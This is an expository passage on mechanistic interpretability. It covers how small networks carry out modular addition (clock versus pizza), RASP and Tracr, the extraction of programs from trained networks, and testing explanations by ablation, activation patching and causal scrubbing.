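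For 50 + 80 with k = 1, each step around the circle is about 3.19 degrees. The number 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 80 is at 254.9 degrees. Their cosines are −0.935 and −0.261, and their sines are 0.354 and −0.965. The first two identities give a cosine of 0.586 and a sine of 0.811, which is the position of 17, at 54.2 degrees. No step has to subtract 113, because the two angles add up to 414.2 degrees, one full turn more than 54.2, and a full turn doesn't change a cosine or a sine.

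The right answer, 17, then scores 1. Its neighbours 16 and 18 are only 3.19 degrees away and score 0.9985, so a small error in the arithmetic could change the result. Using k = 14 instead lowers the scores of 16 and 18 to 0.71, but 9 and 25 now score 0.9985, since eight steps of 14 places make 112, one short of a full turn. Because 113 is prime, every frequency gives two wrong answers a score of 0.9985. Which two depends on the frequency, so the network adds the scores from all five.

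| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Among wrong answers, 1 and 33 tie for the highest total, so the margin is now 2.4, about 1,500 times the margin with one frequency. The trained network doesn't weight the five frequencies equally, but combining them widens the margin in the same way.

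### Checking the account against the network

Periodic weights are only suggestive evidence, so Nanda and colleagues also tested the individual steps. The weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores form a table of 57,856 numbers. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce this table with an error below 0.55% of its size. Each pattern is multiplied by one weighted sum of the neurons' activations. If the account is right, each sum must be a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). These formulas explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in the sums. Five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in the final scores.

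They also found that two of the four attention heads do some of the multiplication. An attention head multiplies the information it carries by an attention weight. In these two heads, both are waves in the inputs with the same frequency, so the result contains products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb). One head uses frequency 35 and the other 52. The remaining two heads together just strengthen the embeddings. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with such products at a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

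The last test was ablation, which means removing a component's contribution during a run or replacing it with something simpler. The table gives the loss on pairs outside the training set. Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums of neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
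| Remove the ten weighted sums and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the scores with the five fitted cosines | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss greatly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, showed the same pattern with three or four key frequencies each, though the frequencies were mostly different.

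These results are strong evidence that the network gets its right answers from the key frequencies, but weaker evidence that the description is complete. A completely faithful description would reproduce the network's loss, whereas the version with five cosines has only a fifth of it. The algorithm doesn't describe the rest of the network's activity, which seems to be noise that slightly harms the answers.

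Knowing the algorithm let the group explain grokking. They tested saved versions of the network from earlier in training, measuring how well each one did with only the key frequencies and without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the wave mechanism, while accuracy on new pairs barely changed. That accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. It adds that the measures usually come from analysing the finished network, so they explain the jump after it has happened. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when it would happen.

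### How ReLU neurons can multiply

The attention heads supply products for frequencies 35 and 52 only. For the other three frequencies, the products have to come from the ReLU layer, but a ReLU neuron never multiplies one input by another. Nanda and colleagues had formulas that matched the neurons' outputs, but they did not explain how the neurons produce them.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found an explanation for a close relative of this network. Their transformers add modulo 59, and their attention layer always gives a and b equal weight. That leaves the ReLU layer as the only place where the network can do anything more than add its inputs together. The explanation starts from another identity:

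cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2·cos(w(a−b)/2)·cos(w(a+b)/2)

Adding the two embeddings therefore gives a wave in a + b. Its size depends on the difference between a and b, and its angle is half what it should be, so the ReLU layer has to double it.

Cutting off the bottom half of a wave, as ReLU does, changes its shape, and the new shape contains a wave of twice the frequency. It also contains a constant, the original wave and some faster ones, which have to go. Each neuron shifts its incoming wave by some angle φ, and its output weights follow a wave shifted by 2φ. If the shifts of many neurons are spread evenly around the circle, the unwanted parts cancel when the network adds the neurons up, and the doubled wave remains. With infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral over φ from −π to π:

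∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a+b−c))

The right-hand side is the score from the third identity above. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so Yip and colleagues describe the layer as doing numerical integration. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to a sum that approximates the area under a curve.

In the network the researchers studied most closely, the output shifts were almost exactly twice the input shifts, and the rectangles missed the true area by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They got these figures by running every input. From the weights alone, they could guarantee only that the error was at most 48% to 70%, because they had no efficient way to calculate how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. Of 151 networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every relevant neuron, and 78 of those clearly showed the doubled shift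 at every key frequency.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found doubled shifts in an even simpler network, which has no attention layer and adds modulo 23. They also explained where each neuron's frequency comes from. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, and all of them grow during training. The frequency that starts out strongest, with its shifts closest to the doubled pattern, grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. They proved this for a simplified version of training. The same process would explain why networks with different starting weights end up with different key frequencies.

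### The clock and the pizza

Fixing a transformer's attention also changes the algorithm it learns. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers that have ordinary attention, like Nanda's, with ones that have fixed attention. It called the algorithm in the first kind the clock and the algorithm in the second kind the pizza.

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
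| 1 | Place a and b on a circle | Place a and b on a circle |
| 2 | Multiply coordinates to get the point at the sum of the angles | Average the two points |
| 3 | Compare that point with every possible answer | Double the angle of the average, then compare with every possible answer |
| Score for c | cos(w(a+b−c)) | \|cos(w(a−b)/2)\| · cos(w(a+b−c)) |

For 50 and 80 with k = 1, the average of the two points is inside the circle at 207.1 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 414.2 degrees, or 54.2 after a full turn, which is the angle of 17. The numbers 0 and 17 have the same sum, but their average is on the opposite side of the centre, at 27.1 degrees. All pairs that sum to 17 have averages on the same line through the centre, and doubling the angle gives 54.2 degrees for both halves of the line. The lines for different sums cut the disc into slices like a pizza.

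The pizza procedure, unlike the clock, works poorly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on a circle. The average of 50 and 107, for example, is only 1.4% of the radius from the centre of this circle, so all the scores at this frequency shrink by the same factor and the right answer barely stands out. A pizza network therefore depends even more on having several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues deleted all but one circle from a pizza network's embedding table, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between a and b.

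Two measurements distinguish the procedures. Distance irrelevance is low if the score of the right answer depends mainly on the difference between a and b, as it should in a pizza network. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in that of b. A pizza network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses should be identical. Their similarity was 99.37% with fixed attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention.

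Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from fixed to ordinary. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched when the attention was closer to ordinary. Many networks used neither algorithm. Of the transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers met a strict criterion for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis.

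Yip and colleagues also found that a network's final scores can be misleading about which algorithm it uses. The scores of their fixed-attention network fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, because most of its neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. On a circle with twice the frequency, 50 and 107 are almost in the same place, so the second wave helps most where the first is weakest. When Yip and colleagues isolated the part of the ReLU layer that doubles the angle, the pizza formula fit its contribution better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the clock formula.

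### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem splits a problem about a large modulus into problems about smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so a sum below 91 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If the first remainder is 3, the sum must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the second is 10, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both series and below 91.

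The theorem doesn't apply directly to 113, which is prime, but the waves do something similar. For 50 + 80, frequency 14 gives high scores to the right answer, 17, and to numbers a few steps of 8 away, such as 1, 9, 25 and 33. McCracken and colleagues call a set like this an approximate coset. Each frequency gives a different set, and only the right answer scores high at every frequency.

They also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For addition modulo 113, by their formula, four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. Twelve frequencies would be enough for a modulus of a million.

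Their experiments covered networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and both prime and composite moduli. The number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. In most of the networks, accuracy stayed at 100% when each first-layer neuron was replaced with the best-fitting sum of a simple wave in a and a matching one in b. With the composite modulus 66, the networks tended to use frequencies for which the sets are exact. The simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding table, use every available frequency. Adding a table or a layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

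Largely the same group, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), made a stronger claim in a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and also examined the original clock and pizza networks from Zhong and colleagues. In both originals, the inputs to a group of neurons that share a frequency formed the filled disc that the pizza procedure predicts. They conclude that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice" and that ordinary attention adds only a weak non-linearity. They also found that neither of Zhong's measurements always separates networks with fixed attention from those with ordinary attention. However, their comparison shows a large average difference in gradient symmetricity, so the two kinds of network are alike in only some respects.

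Work from 2026 has not settled the question. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, accepts that McCracken and colleagues unified the known algorithms, and extends the clock to multiplication modulo a prime, which becomes addition when the numbers are replaced by their discrete logarithms. But *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports networks that add modulo 31 and look like clocks under each of several training rules. Their distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, and adding the pizza formula to the description explained at most 0.12% more of the variance. Both measurements use the final scores, which were misleading for Yip's network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found high distance irrelevance in networks that keep the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, and whose first layer did not form a clock's single circle. The 2026 measurements are therefore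 stronger evidence against a plain pizza than for a clock.

Part of the disagreement is about the level of description, as with the three accounts of bubble sort. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. At their level, clock and pizza both narrow down the answer with several overlapping sets. They discovered something the networks have in common, but their description doesn't show that 50 and 107 are a difficult pair for one frequency of a pizza network. Finding where a particular network is weak requires the finer description.

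### The five questions

1. What does it compute? Nanda's network computes the sum of two numbers modulo 113, and running all 12,769 pairs is enough to check this. Quicksort works on lists of any length, but these weights work for one modulus only. The network has no symbol for a number above 112.

2. By which steps? It looks up points on five circles, combines them into points for the sum, and compares these with every possible answer. The middle step is the least certain. Yip and colleagues explained the ReLU layer in networks with fixed attention, while in Nanda's network attention does part of the multiplication, and 79 of the 512 neurons don't fit the formulas well.

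3. Why is that correct? For the algorithm on paper, the trigonometric identities are a proof, and they hold for any modulus. The network only approximates the algorithm, so a proof about the network must also limit the errors. The limits that Yip and colleagues derived from the weights cover one layer and are more than ten times the actual errors.

4. Where does it fail? A network that gets nearly every pair right has few failures to explain, but the mechanism does predict which wrong answers come closest. He and colleagues derived this for an idealised network without attention that uses every frequency and squares its inputs where the trained one applies ReLU. The factor that depends on the difference between a and b creates two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. For 50 and 80 modulo 113, the closest wrong answers would be 100 and 47.

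5. Could one rebuild it, or change it on purpose? As McCracken and colleagues recount, Andrey Gromov constructed a solution by hand for a simple network of the squaring kind. He and colleagues changed a trained network by swapping its ReLU for other functions without any retraining. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the contributions from x cancel when the shifts are evenly spread, so only |x| should matter. With |x| or x² in place of ReLU, accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³, it fell to about 4%, which is what guessing among 23 answers would give.

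## Programs written as weights, and weights rewritten as programs

Nanda and colleagues had to reverse-engineer their network without knowing what kind of algorithm to look for. A programming language limited to a transformer's operations would narrow the search. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one called RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language.

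A RASP program starts with two lists, the input items and their positions, and turns them into new lists of the same length. Elementwise operations compute something at each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do. To move information between positions, a program first uses "select", which checks a rule for every pair of positions, such as "the item there is smaller than the item here". It then uses "aggregate", which gives each position the average of some value over the positions it selected. Together, the two operations act like an attention head, except that a real head can also give the selected positions unequal weights.

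### Sorting without recursion

The RASP sorting program counts, for each item, how many other items are smaller. In the list 7, 3, 5, two items are smaller than 7, none are smaller than 3, and one is smaller than 5, so their ranks are 2, 0 and 1. Each output position then selects the item whose rank equals the position's number and copies it, so position 0 gets the 3, position 1 the 5 and position 2 the 7. If two items are equal, the program counts the earlier one as smaller, so they get different ranks. The program is correct because an item's rank is the number of items that come before it in sorted order, which is also its position when counting from 0.

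Attention computes averages, so the program counts indirectly. It puts a marker with the value 1 in front of the list and gives every other item the value 0. For each item, attention then averages these values over the marker and all smaller items. If there are w smaller items, the average is 1/(1+w), and an elementwise operation can recover w from it.

| Item | Averages over | Average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
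| 7 | marker, 3, 5 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 3 | marker | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | marker, 3 | 1/2 | 1 |

This program fits into two layers with one attention head each. It compares every item with every item, which makes 36 comparisons for six numbers and a trillion for a million, far more than quicksort usually needs. But an attention layer compares all pairs at once anyway, so the program takes two layers whatever the order of the list. It is more likely to fail on long lists, because the averages for 999 and 1,000 smaller items differ by only about a millionth, so a small error would mix up the ranks.

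Transformers are poorly suited to quicksort. Quicksort has to work in rounds, because it cannot choose the next pivots until it has split the list. A million elements need about 20 rounds even if every split is perfect, and nearly a million in the worst case. A transformer, however, has the same number of layers for every input, so RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) explains that the language allows only operations that can run in parallel.

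Anyone who takes a transformer apart should therefore expect to find a few broad steps, in which many positions count, match or look something up at once. Nanda's network works this way, scoring all 113 possible answers together. The limit applies to a single pass through the layers. A language model that writes out intermediate results makes a new pass for every token, so it can carry out longer procedures.

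A short program for a task does not mean that training will find it. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers to sort lists of up to 100 items, drawn from 100 symbols. With the two layers that the program needs, average accuracy was 99.8%. Removing a layer should have ruled the program out, yet accuracy only fell to 99.0%, and with a second head in the remaining layer it was 99.9%. (On the task of reversing a list, removing a layer cut accuracy from 99.9% to 23.1%.)

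The one-layer sorters spread their attention almost evenly over the list. Weiss and colleagues concluded that these models probably use a form of bucket sort, which counts how often each of the 100 symbols occurs. If the counts are one 3, one 5 and one 7, the output at position 1 (counting from 0) must be 5, and the model can determine this without comparing any items. This method works only because the set of symbols is small.

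The group also got a transformer to learn attention patterns like those of the ranking program by penalizing deviations from them during training. That network reached 99.0% accuracy, so weights can hold the program even though nothing in ordinary training favored it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) similarly cautions that large transformers are likely to start out with a chaotic mixture of many computations, even if a short RASP program would solve the task.

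### Compiling a program into weights

Weiss and colleagues could work out how many layers and heads a program needs, but they did not produce the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler from Google DeepMind that does.

Tracr first lists the program's variables and all the values each can take, then reserves part of the residual stream for each variable. Some variables get a single number, while others get one slot for each possible value, with a 1 in the slot for the current value and 0 in the rest. Tracr turns elementwise operations into ordinary layers, many of which work as lookup tables, and turns each pair of select and aggregate into an attention head. It then arranges these components so that each comes after those whose results it uses.

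One example program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "x a c x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network's residual stream has 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds the fraction.

Researchers can test their methods on networks like this because the source code is the correct answer, which nobody has for an ordinary trained network. Lindner and colleagues compare working without that answer to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at a familiar shape. Other researchers soon used Tracr to evaluate a method that finds circuits automatically. Sun and Toneva mention a 2024 collection of 86 RASP programs with their compiled networks.

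A method that works on compiled networks can still fail on trained ones, because the two kinds of weights look very different.

| | Compiled by Tracr | Typical of trained transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Each has its own place in the residual stream, in every layer | Many share the same dimensions |
| Attention | Equal weight on selected positions, almost none elsewhere | Any mixture of weights |
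| Output | The program's exact result | Probabilities, which many components nudge up or down |

In a compiled network, a researcher can read a variable directly from the right number in the residual stream. A method that relies on this would work well on compiled networks but be useless on trained ones. Lindner and colleagues therefore call success on compiled networks "a minimum bar" for a method.

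They also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression matrix, with a penalty for changing any layer's output. The network that computes the fraction of x's worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting network also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the source code no longer described it exactly. Its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original's (1 means the same direction), and it apparently stored the rank as a single number, whereas the compiler had given each possible rank its own slot.

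### From a recurrent network to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) goes in the opposite direction, from weights to program. Its system, MIPS, trains a recurrent network on a task and then automatically converts it into a Python program. A recurrent network already works as a loop, so the remaining step is to find out what happens in each pass.

MIPS first searches for a very small network that gets every answer right on a large batch of test examples. Then it simplifies the weights. The hidden state can be written in many coordinate systems without affecting the answers, as long as the weights change to match, so MIPS chooses coordinates that make many weights 0 or 1. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

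Next, it collects the hidden states that the network produces on many inputs. For a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters. That makes the network a finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. Four states can encode two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the clusters and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. With s and t as the next digits of the two numbers, the resulting program repeats two formulas:

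new digit = carry XOR s XOR t

new carry = 1 if carry + s + t is more than 1, otherwise 0

This is the column addition taught in school, done in base two. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program starts from the right. The first two columns each give 0 and carry 1, and the third gives 1, so the result is 100, which is 4.

If a task involves whole numbers, the hidden states tend to form a regular grid instead of a few clusters. Suppose they lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 on a line. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can treat these states as the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. It then searches for short formulas that reproduce the table of states.

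MIPS found fully correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 when given example inputs and outputs and three attempts at each task. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks on which their recurrent networks reached 100% accuracy, so for the 30 tasks MIPS failed, a network had learned the task but MIPS could not extract a correct program from it.

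They describe two main reasons for these failures. Sometimes noise in the hidden states puts a few wrong entries in the table, and then no simple formula fits it, as happened when the task was to subtract the absolute values of consecutive numbers. Other networks, such as those that output the most frequent number so far, store continuous quantities and don't behave like finite-state machines.

Even a short, correct Python program can be hard to understand. One of the programs for adding up the last five numbers has five variables and updates one of them to b − c − d − e + x + 480, where x is the latest number. Another short Python program for the same task, from a network whose weights MIPS had simplified, stores the last five numbers and adds them, so it is obvious why it gives the right answers.

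Michaud and colleagues also translated the binary addition program into Dafny, the proof tool that Certezeanu and colleagues used on quicksort. With their hand-written annotations, Dafny proved that the program correctly adds any two ten-digit binary numbers, ignoring a carry out of the last column. There are only about a million such pairs, so a computer could also have checked them all. The proof covers the Python program but not the rounding and clustering used to extract it from the network, so the network itself might still fail on some pair.

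### Decompiling transformers

One way to avoid difficult extraction is to train only networks that are easy to print as programs. Lindner and colleagues mention that Friedman, Wettig and Chen built on Tracr in 2023 to learn such "transformer programs" from data. Each component reads and writes designated variables, and attention is "hard", so each position reads from a single position instead of mixing information from many. Weight-sparse language models use a looser constraint: most of their weights are forced to zero. A program printed from a constrained network explains that network, but an ordinary transformer trained on the same task may work differently.

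In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) developed a two-stage method for transformers trained in the ordinary way. The first stage translates the transformer exactly into a program in a version of RASP they defined, which allows unequal attention weights. They proved that any transformer of GPT-2's general design has an equivalent program in this version. The proof assumes that the network's normalisation steps, which rescale activations according to how spread out they are, could be replaced with fixed linear operations.

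The exact program is far too long to be a useful explanation, because it has a separate variable for every route that information can take through the network. It starts with two variables, the tokens and their positions. In each layer, every attention head adds a new version of every existing variable, and the ordinary layer adds one more. With four heads per layer, there are 11 variables after one layer, 56 after two and 281 after three. By the same rule, the program for the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would have almost 50 trillion.

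In the second stage, Huang and colleagues therefore remove everything that has little effect on the output. They do this in steps, so they never have to write out the full program. They also try to replace tables of learned numbers with simple rules, such as "attend to the same token" or "attend to the previous position". They accept the shortened program if, on at least 90% of inputs, it makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training.

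The method often produced short, readable programs for small transformers that worked on inputs longer than those in their training data. One program finds the majority symbol by counting. Another copies a sequence by finding where the current token appeared earlier and repeating what came after it, and a third tracks open brackets. Decompilation failed for transformers that did not work on longer inputs. Earlier researchers had suggested that transformers work on longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task, and Huang and colleagues found such programs inside the trained networks.

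They take the failures as a sign that the other networks rely on more tangled mechanisms. That may be right, but the assumption about normalisation also tends to hold in the networks that handle longer inputs, so the method was better suited to those networks. The 90% threshold is also lenient, because a program can pass while disagreeing with the network on one input in ten, and those may be the inputs on which the network makes unusual mistakes. We can use a program to find out where a network fails only if it reproduces the network's errors as well as its correct answers.

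### Training that starts from a known algorithm

MIPS and decompilation both search for an algorithm after training. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, instead started with weights that carry out a known algorithm and limited how far training could move them. Engineers have often modelled a network's layers on the steps of an algorithm, but after ordinary training the weights may no longer have a clear relation to that algorithm.

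They classified images by texture, using an algorithm called the scattering transform. It compares each part of an image with wavelets, which are small ripple patterns of various sizes and orientations, and records how strongly each one matches. It then applies wavelets to these records and averages the results over the image. The averages describe a texture without depending on exactly where each thread or pebble lies. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, can compute the transform exactly if its filters start out as the right wavelets.

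Zhang and colleagues first kept the filters fixed and trained a final layer to assign images to classes. They then trained the whole network, with a penalty that grew with the filters' distance from their starting values. They compared the result with the fixed algorithm, with the same network started from random weights, and with a rival design that keeps the wavelets fixed but learns how to combine their outputs. The table gives the percentage of test images each classified correctly, with the smallest share of the training data they tried and with all of it.

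| Images and share of training data | Fixed algorithm | Trained from it, no penalty | Trained from it, strongest penalty | Random start | Rival design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures), 10% | 17.2 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 11.1 | 6.9 |
| DTD, all | 35.4 | 43.3 | 40.8 | 34.1 | 21.9 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images), 0.5% | 27.8 | 64.8 | 62.8 | 45.4 | 43.9 |
| EuroSAT, all | 87.1 | 94.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
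| MINC-2500 (materials), 0.2% | 9.0 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 11.9 | 15.0 |
| MINC-2500, all | 40.6 | 57.2 | 50.0 | 55.4 | 69.6 |
| SuroTex (textures), 2% | 34.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| SuroTex, all | 94.6 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 98.8 | 99.5 |

Starting from the algorithm helped most when there was little training data. With the full training set, its advantage over a random start shrank, and the rival design did much better on MINC-2500, whose images look least like pure textures.

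The penalty lowered accuracy in every row but kept the filters close to the original wavelets. At the strongest setting, their orientations and frequencies hardly changed, whereas without a penalty they shifted considerably on three of the four collections. The penalty also reduced overfitting. On the full MINC-2500 data, the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 20 percentage points to 3. Zhang and colleagues had reason to expect this, since they proved an upper limit on a related gap, and that limit grows with the distance the weights may move and shrinks with more training examples.

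Researchers who use this method give up some accuracy and still don't get an exact description of the network. Zhang and colleagues say only that the trained network "roughly retains" the interpretation it started with. On the full MINC-2500 data, the fixed algorithm classified 40.6% of images correctly, and the network with the strongest penalty classified 50.0% correctly. The improvement came from changes to the weights that the original algorithm doesn't describe, including new connections between the outputs of different filters.

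The approach also needs a suitable algorithm to start from. Research on textures had already supplied one, but there is no equivalent for language. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language.

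## Testing a proposed algorithm by changing activations

A description of a network's algorithm may be wrong, whether it comes from reading the weights, decompiling them or the algorithm that training started with. Researchers usually check it by changing the network's activations and comparing the effect on the output with what the description predicts. The simplest tests show only that a component matters, while the strictest check every step of the description at once.

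### Removing a component

Ablating a component should hurt performance if the component contributes to the computation, and change little otherwise. Nanda and colleagues checked both predictions for the modular addition network by removing the key frequencies and then the others. Later layers still need some input in place of the ablated component's output, so the researcher has to choose replacement values, and the choice affects the result.

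The ten-weight network that finds the smaller of two numbers is simple enough that we can calculate the exact effect of changing an activation. Its first hidden state holds the first number. Suppose both numbers are random, between 0 and 10, and we overwrite that state before the second number arrives.

| Replacement for the first hidden state | What the network then does | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
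| None | Compares the second number with the first | 100% |
| Zeros | Compares the second number with 0, so it always answers position 0 | 50% |
| The state's average | Compares the second number with 5 | 75% |
| The state from another random input | Compares the second number with an unrelated one | 67% |

Each replacement destroys the only record of the first number, yet accuracy varies from 50% to 75% depending on which replacement is used. Zeros represent a first number of 0, so they are not a neutral choice. The average does best because it represents 5, which is a good guess for the missing number.

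*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 article by Lawrence Chan and others at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argues for resampling ablation, the replacement in the last row. People who say that a component doesn't matter usually mean that its activations carry no relevant information about the current input, not that later layers never use them. Resampling ablation tests that claim directly because it substitutes activations from a random other input, which have all the usual statistical properties but no connection to the right answer. Replacing activations with zeros or averages can put the later layers into states that never occur in ordinary runs.

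### Patching between two inputs

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other input deliberately. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the usual set-up for predicting who receives something. A normal prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has the same structure but three different names, so no name is repeated and neither of the first two is the obvious answer. If replacing a component's activation in the normal run with its activation from the corrupted run weakens the preference for "Mary", that component carried information about the names.

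The same operation can test a whole circuit. Kevin Wang and colleagues had proposed one for this task in GPT-2. To test such a circuit, researchers run the normal prompt, replace the activations of everything outside the circuit, and calculate

share recovered = (logit of the right name − logit of the wrong name, with replacements) ÷ (the same difference in the intact network).

A score of 100% means the circuit separates the two names as strongly as the whole network does. A high score is evidence that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but not evidence of which steps it uses. In the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied, 85 different circuits would have passed.

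### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests the steps as well. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a diagram of intermediate variables and specifies which part of the network computes each one. The procedure then replaces activations throughout the network, in a single run, wherever the hypothesis implies that this should not affect performance.

Suppose a network reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is above 3. Under the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two results, while the third number and another part, C, are irrelevant. The procedure tests this on the input 5, 6, 7 by working backwards from the output.

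1. D's result for 5, 6, 7 should be "yes". Pick a random input for which it should also be "yes", such as 8, 0, 4.
2. For 8, 0, 4, A's result should be "yes" and B's should be "no". Pick a random input that gives "yes" for A, such as 4, 1, 9, and another that gives "no" for B, such as 2, 3, 6.
3. A should use only the first number, so keep the 4 and take the other two numbers from another random input, which gives 4, 9, 5. In the same way, keep B's second number, 3, and replace the others, which gives 6, 3, 1.
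4. C should not matter, so compute it on any random input, such as 1, 7, 2.

D now combines activations from three unrelated inputs, and no part of the network has received 5, 6, 7. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still "yes". If D also depends on C, or on how far above 3 the first number is, the replacements may change the answer. The researcher repeats this for many inputs and compares the average performance with the intact network's.

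Causal scrubbing only makes changes that should leave performance unchanged if the hypothesis is correct, unlike the interchange interventions used to test causal abstraction. More detailed hypotheses permit more replacements, so a vague hypothesis passes easily.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. A string is balanced if it has equally many opening and closing brackets and, counting from the right, there are never more opening than closing ones. The researchers already had an explanation from earlier work of how the network checks this, and they split it into three claims.

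1. Three attention heads supply all the important information to the output. Two of them check that the numbers of brackets are equal and that the first bracket is an opening one. The third checks the running count.
2. The first two heads read from the position of the first bracket, where an earlier head has stored the proportion of opening brackets in the string.
3. The third head reads from every position whether the running count fails there.

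| Hypothesis | Performance kept | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matters (the intact network) | 100% | 0.0003 | 99.99% |
| Claim 1 | 93% | 0.30 | 91% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 88% | 0.53 | 87% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 84% | 0.68 | 88% |
| All three claims | 72% | 1.22 | 82% |
| Nothing matters (shuffled outputs) | 0% | 4.30 | 61% |

The full hypothesis combines activations from up to 51 strings in one run, so small inaccuracies add up. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was reasonably accurate but missed some of the routes information takes, or misidentified some of the features.

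The figure of 72% makes the explanation look better than it is. Only 26% of the test strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, less than half of 1.22. The researchers acknowledged this problem after publication. The scrubbed network is right more often than such a program, but its predictions are extremely confident, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss.

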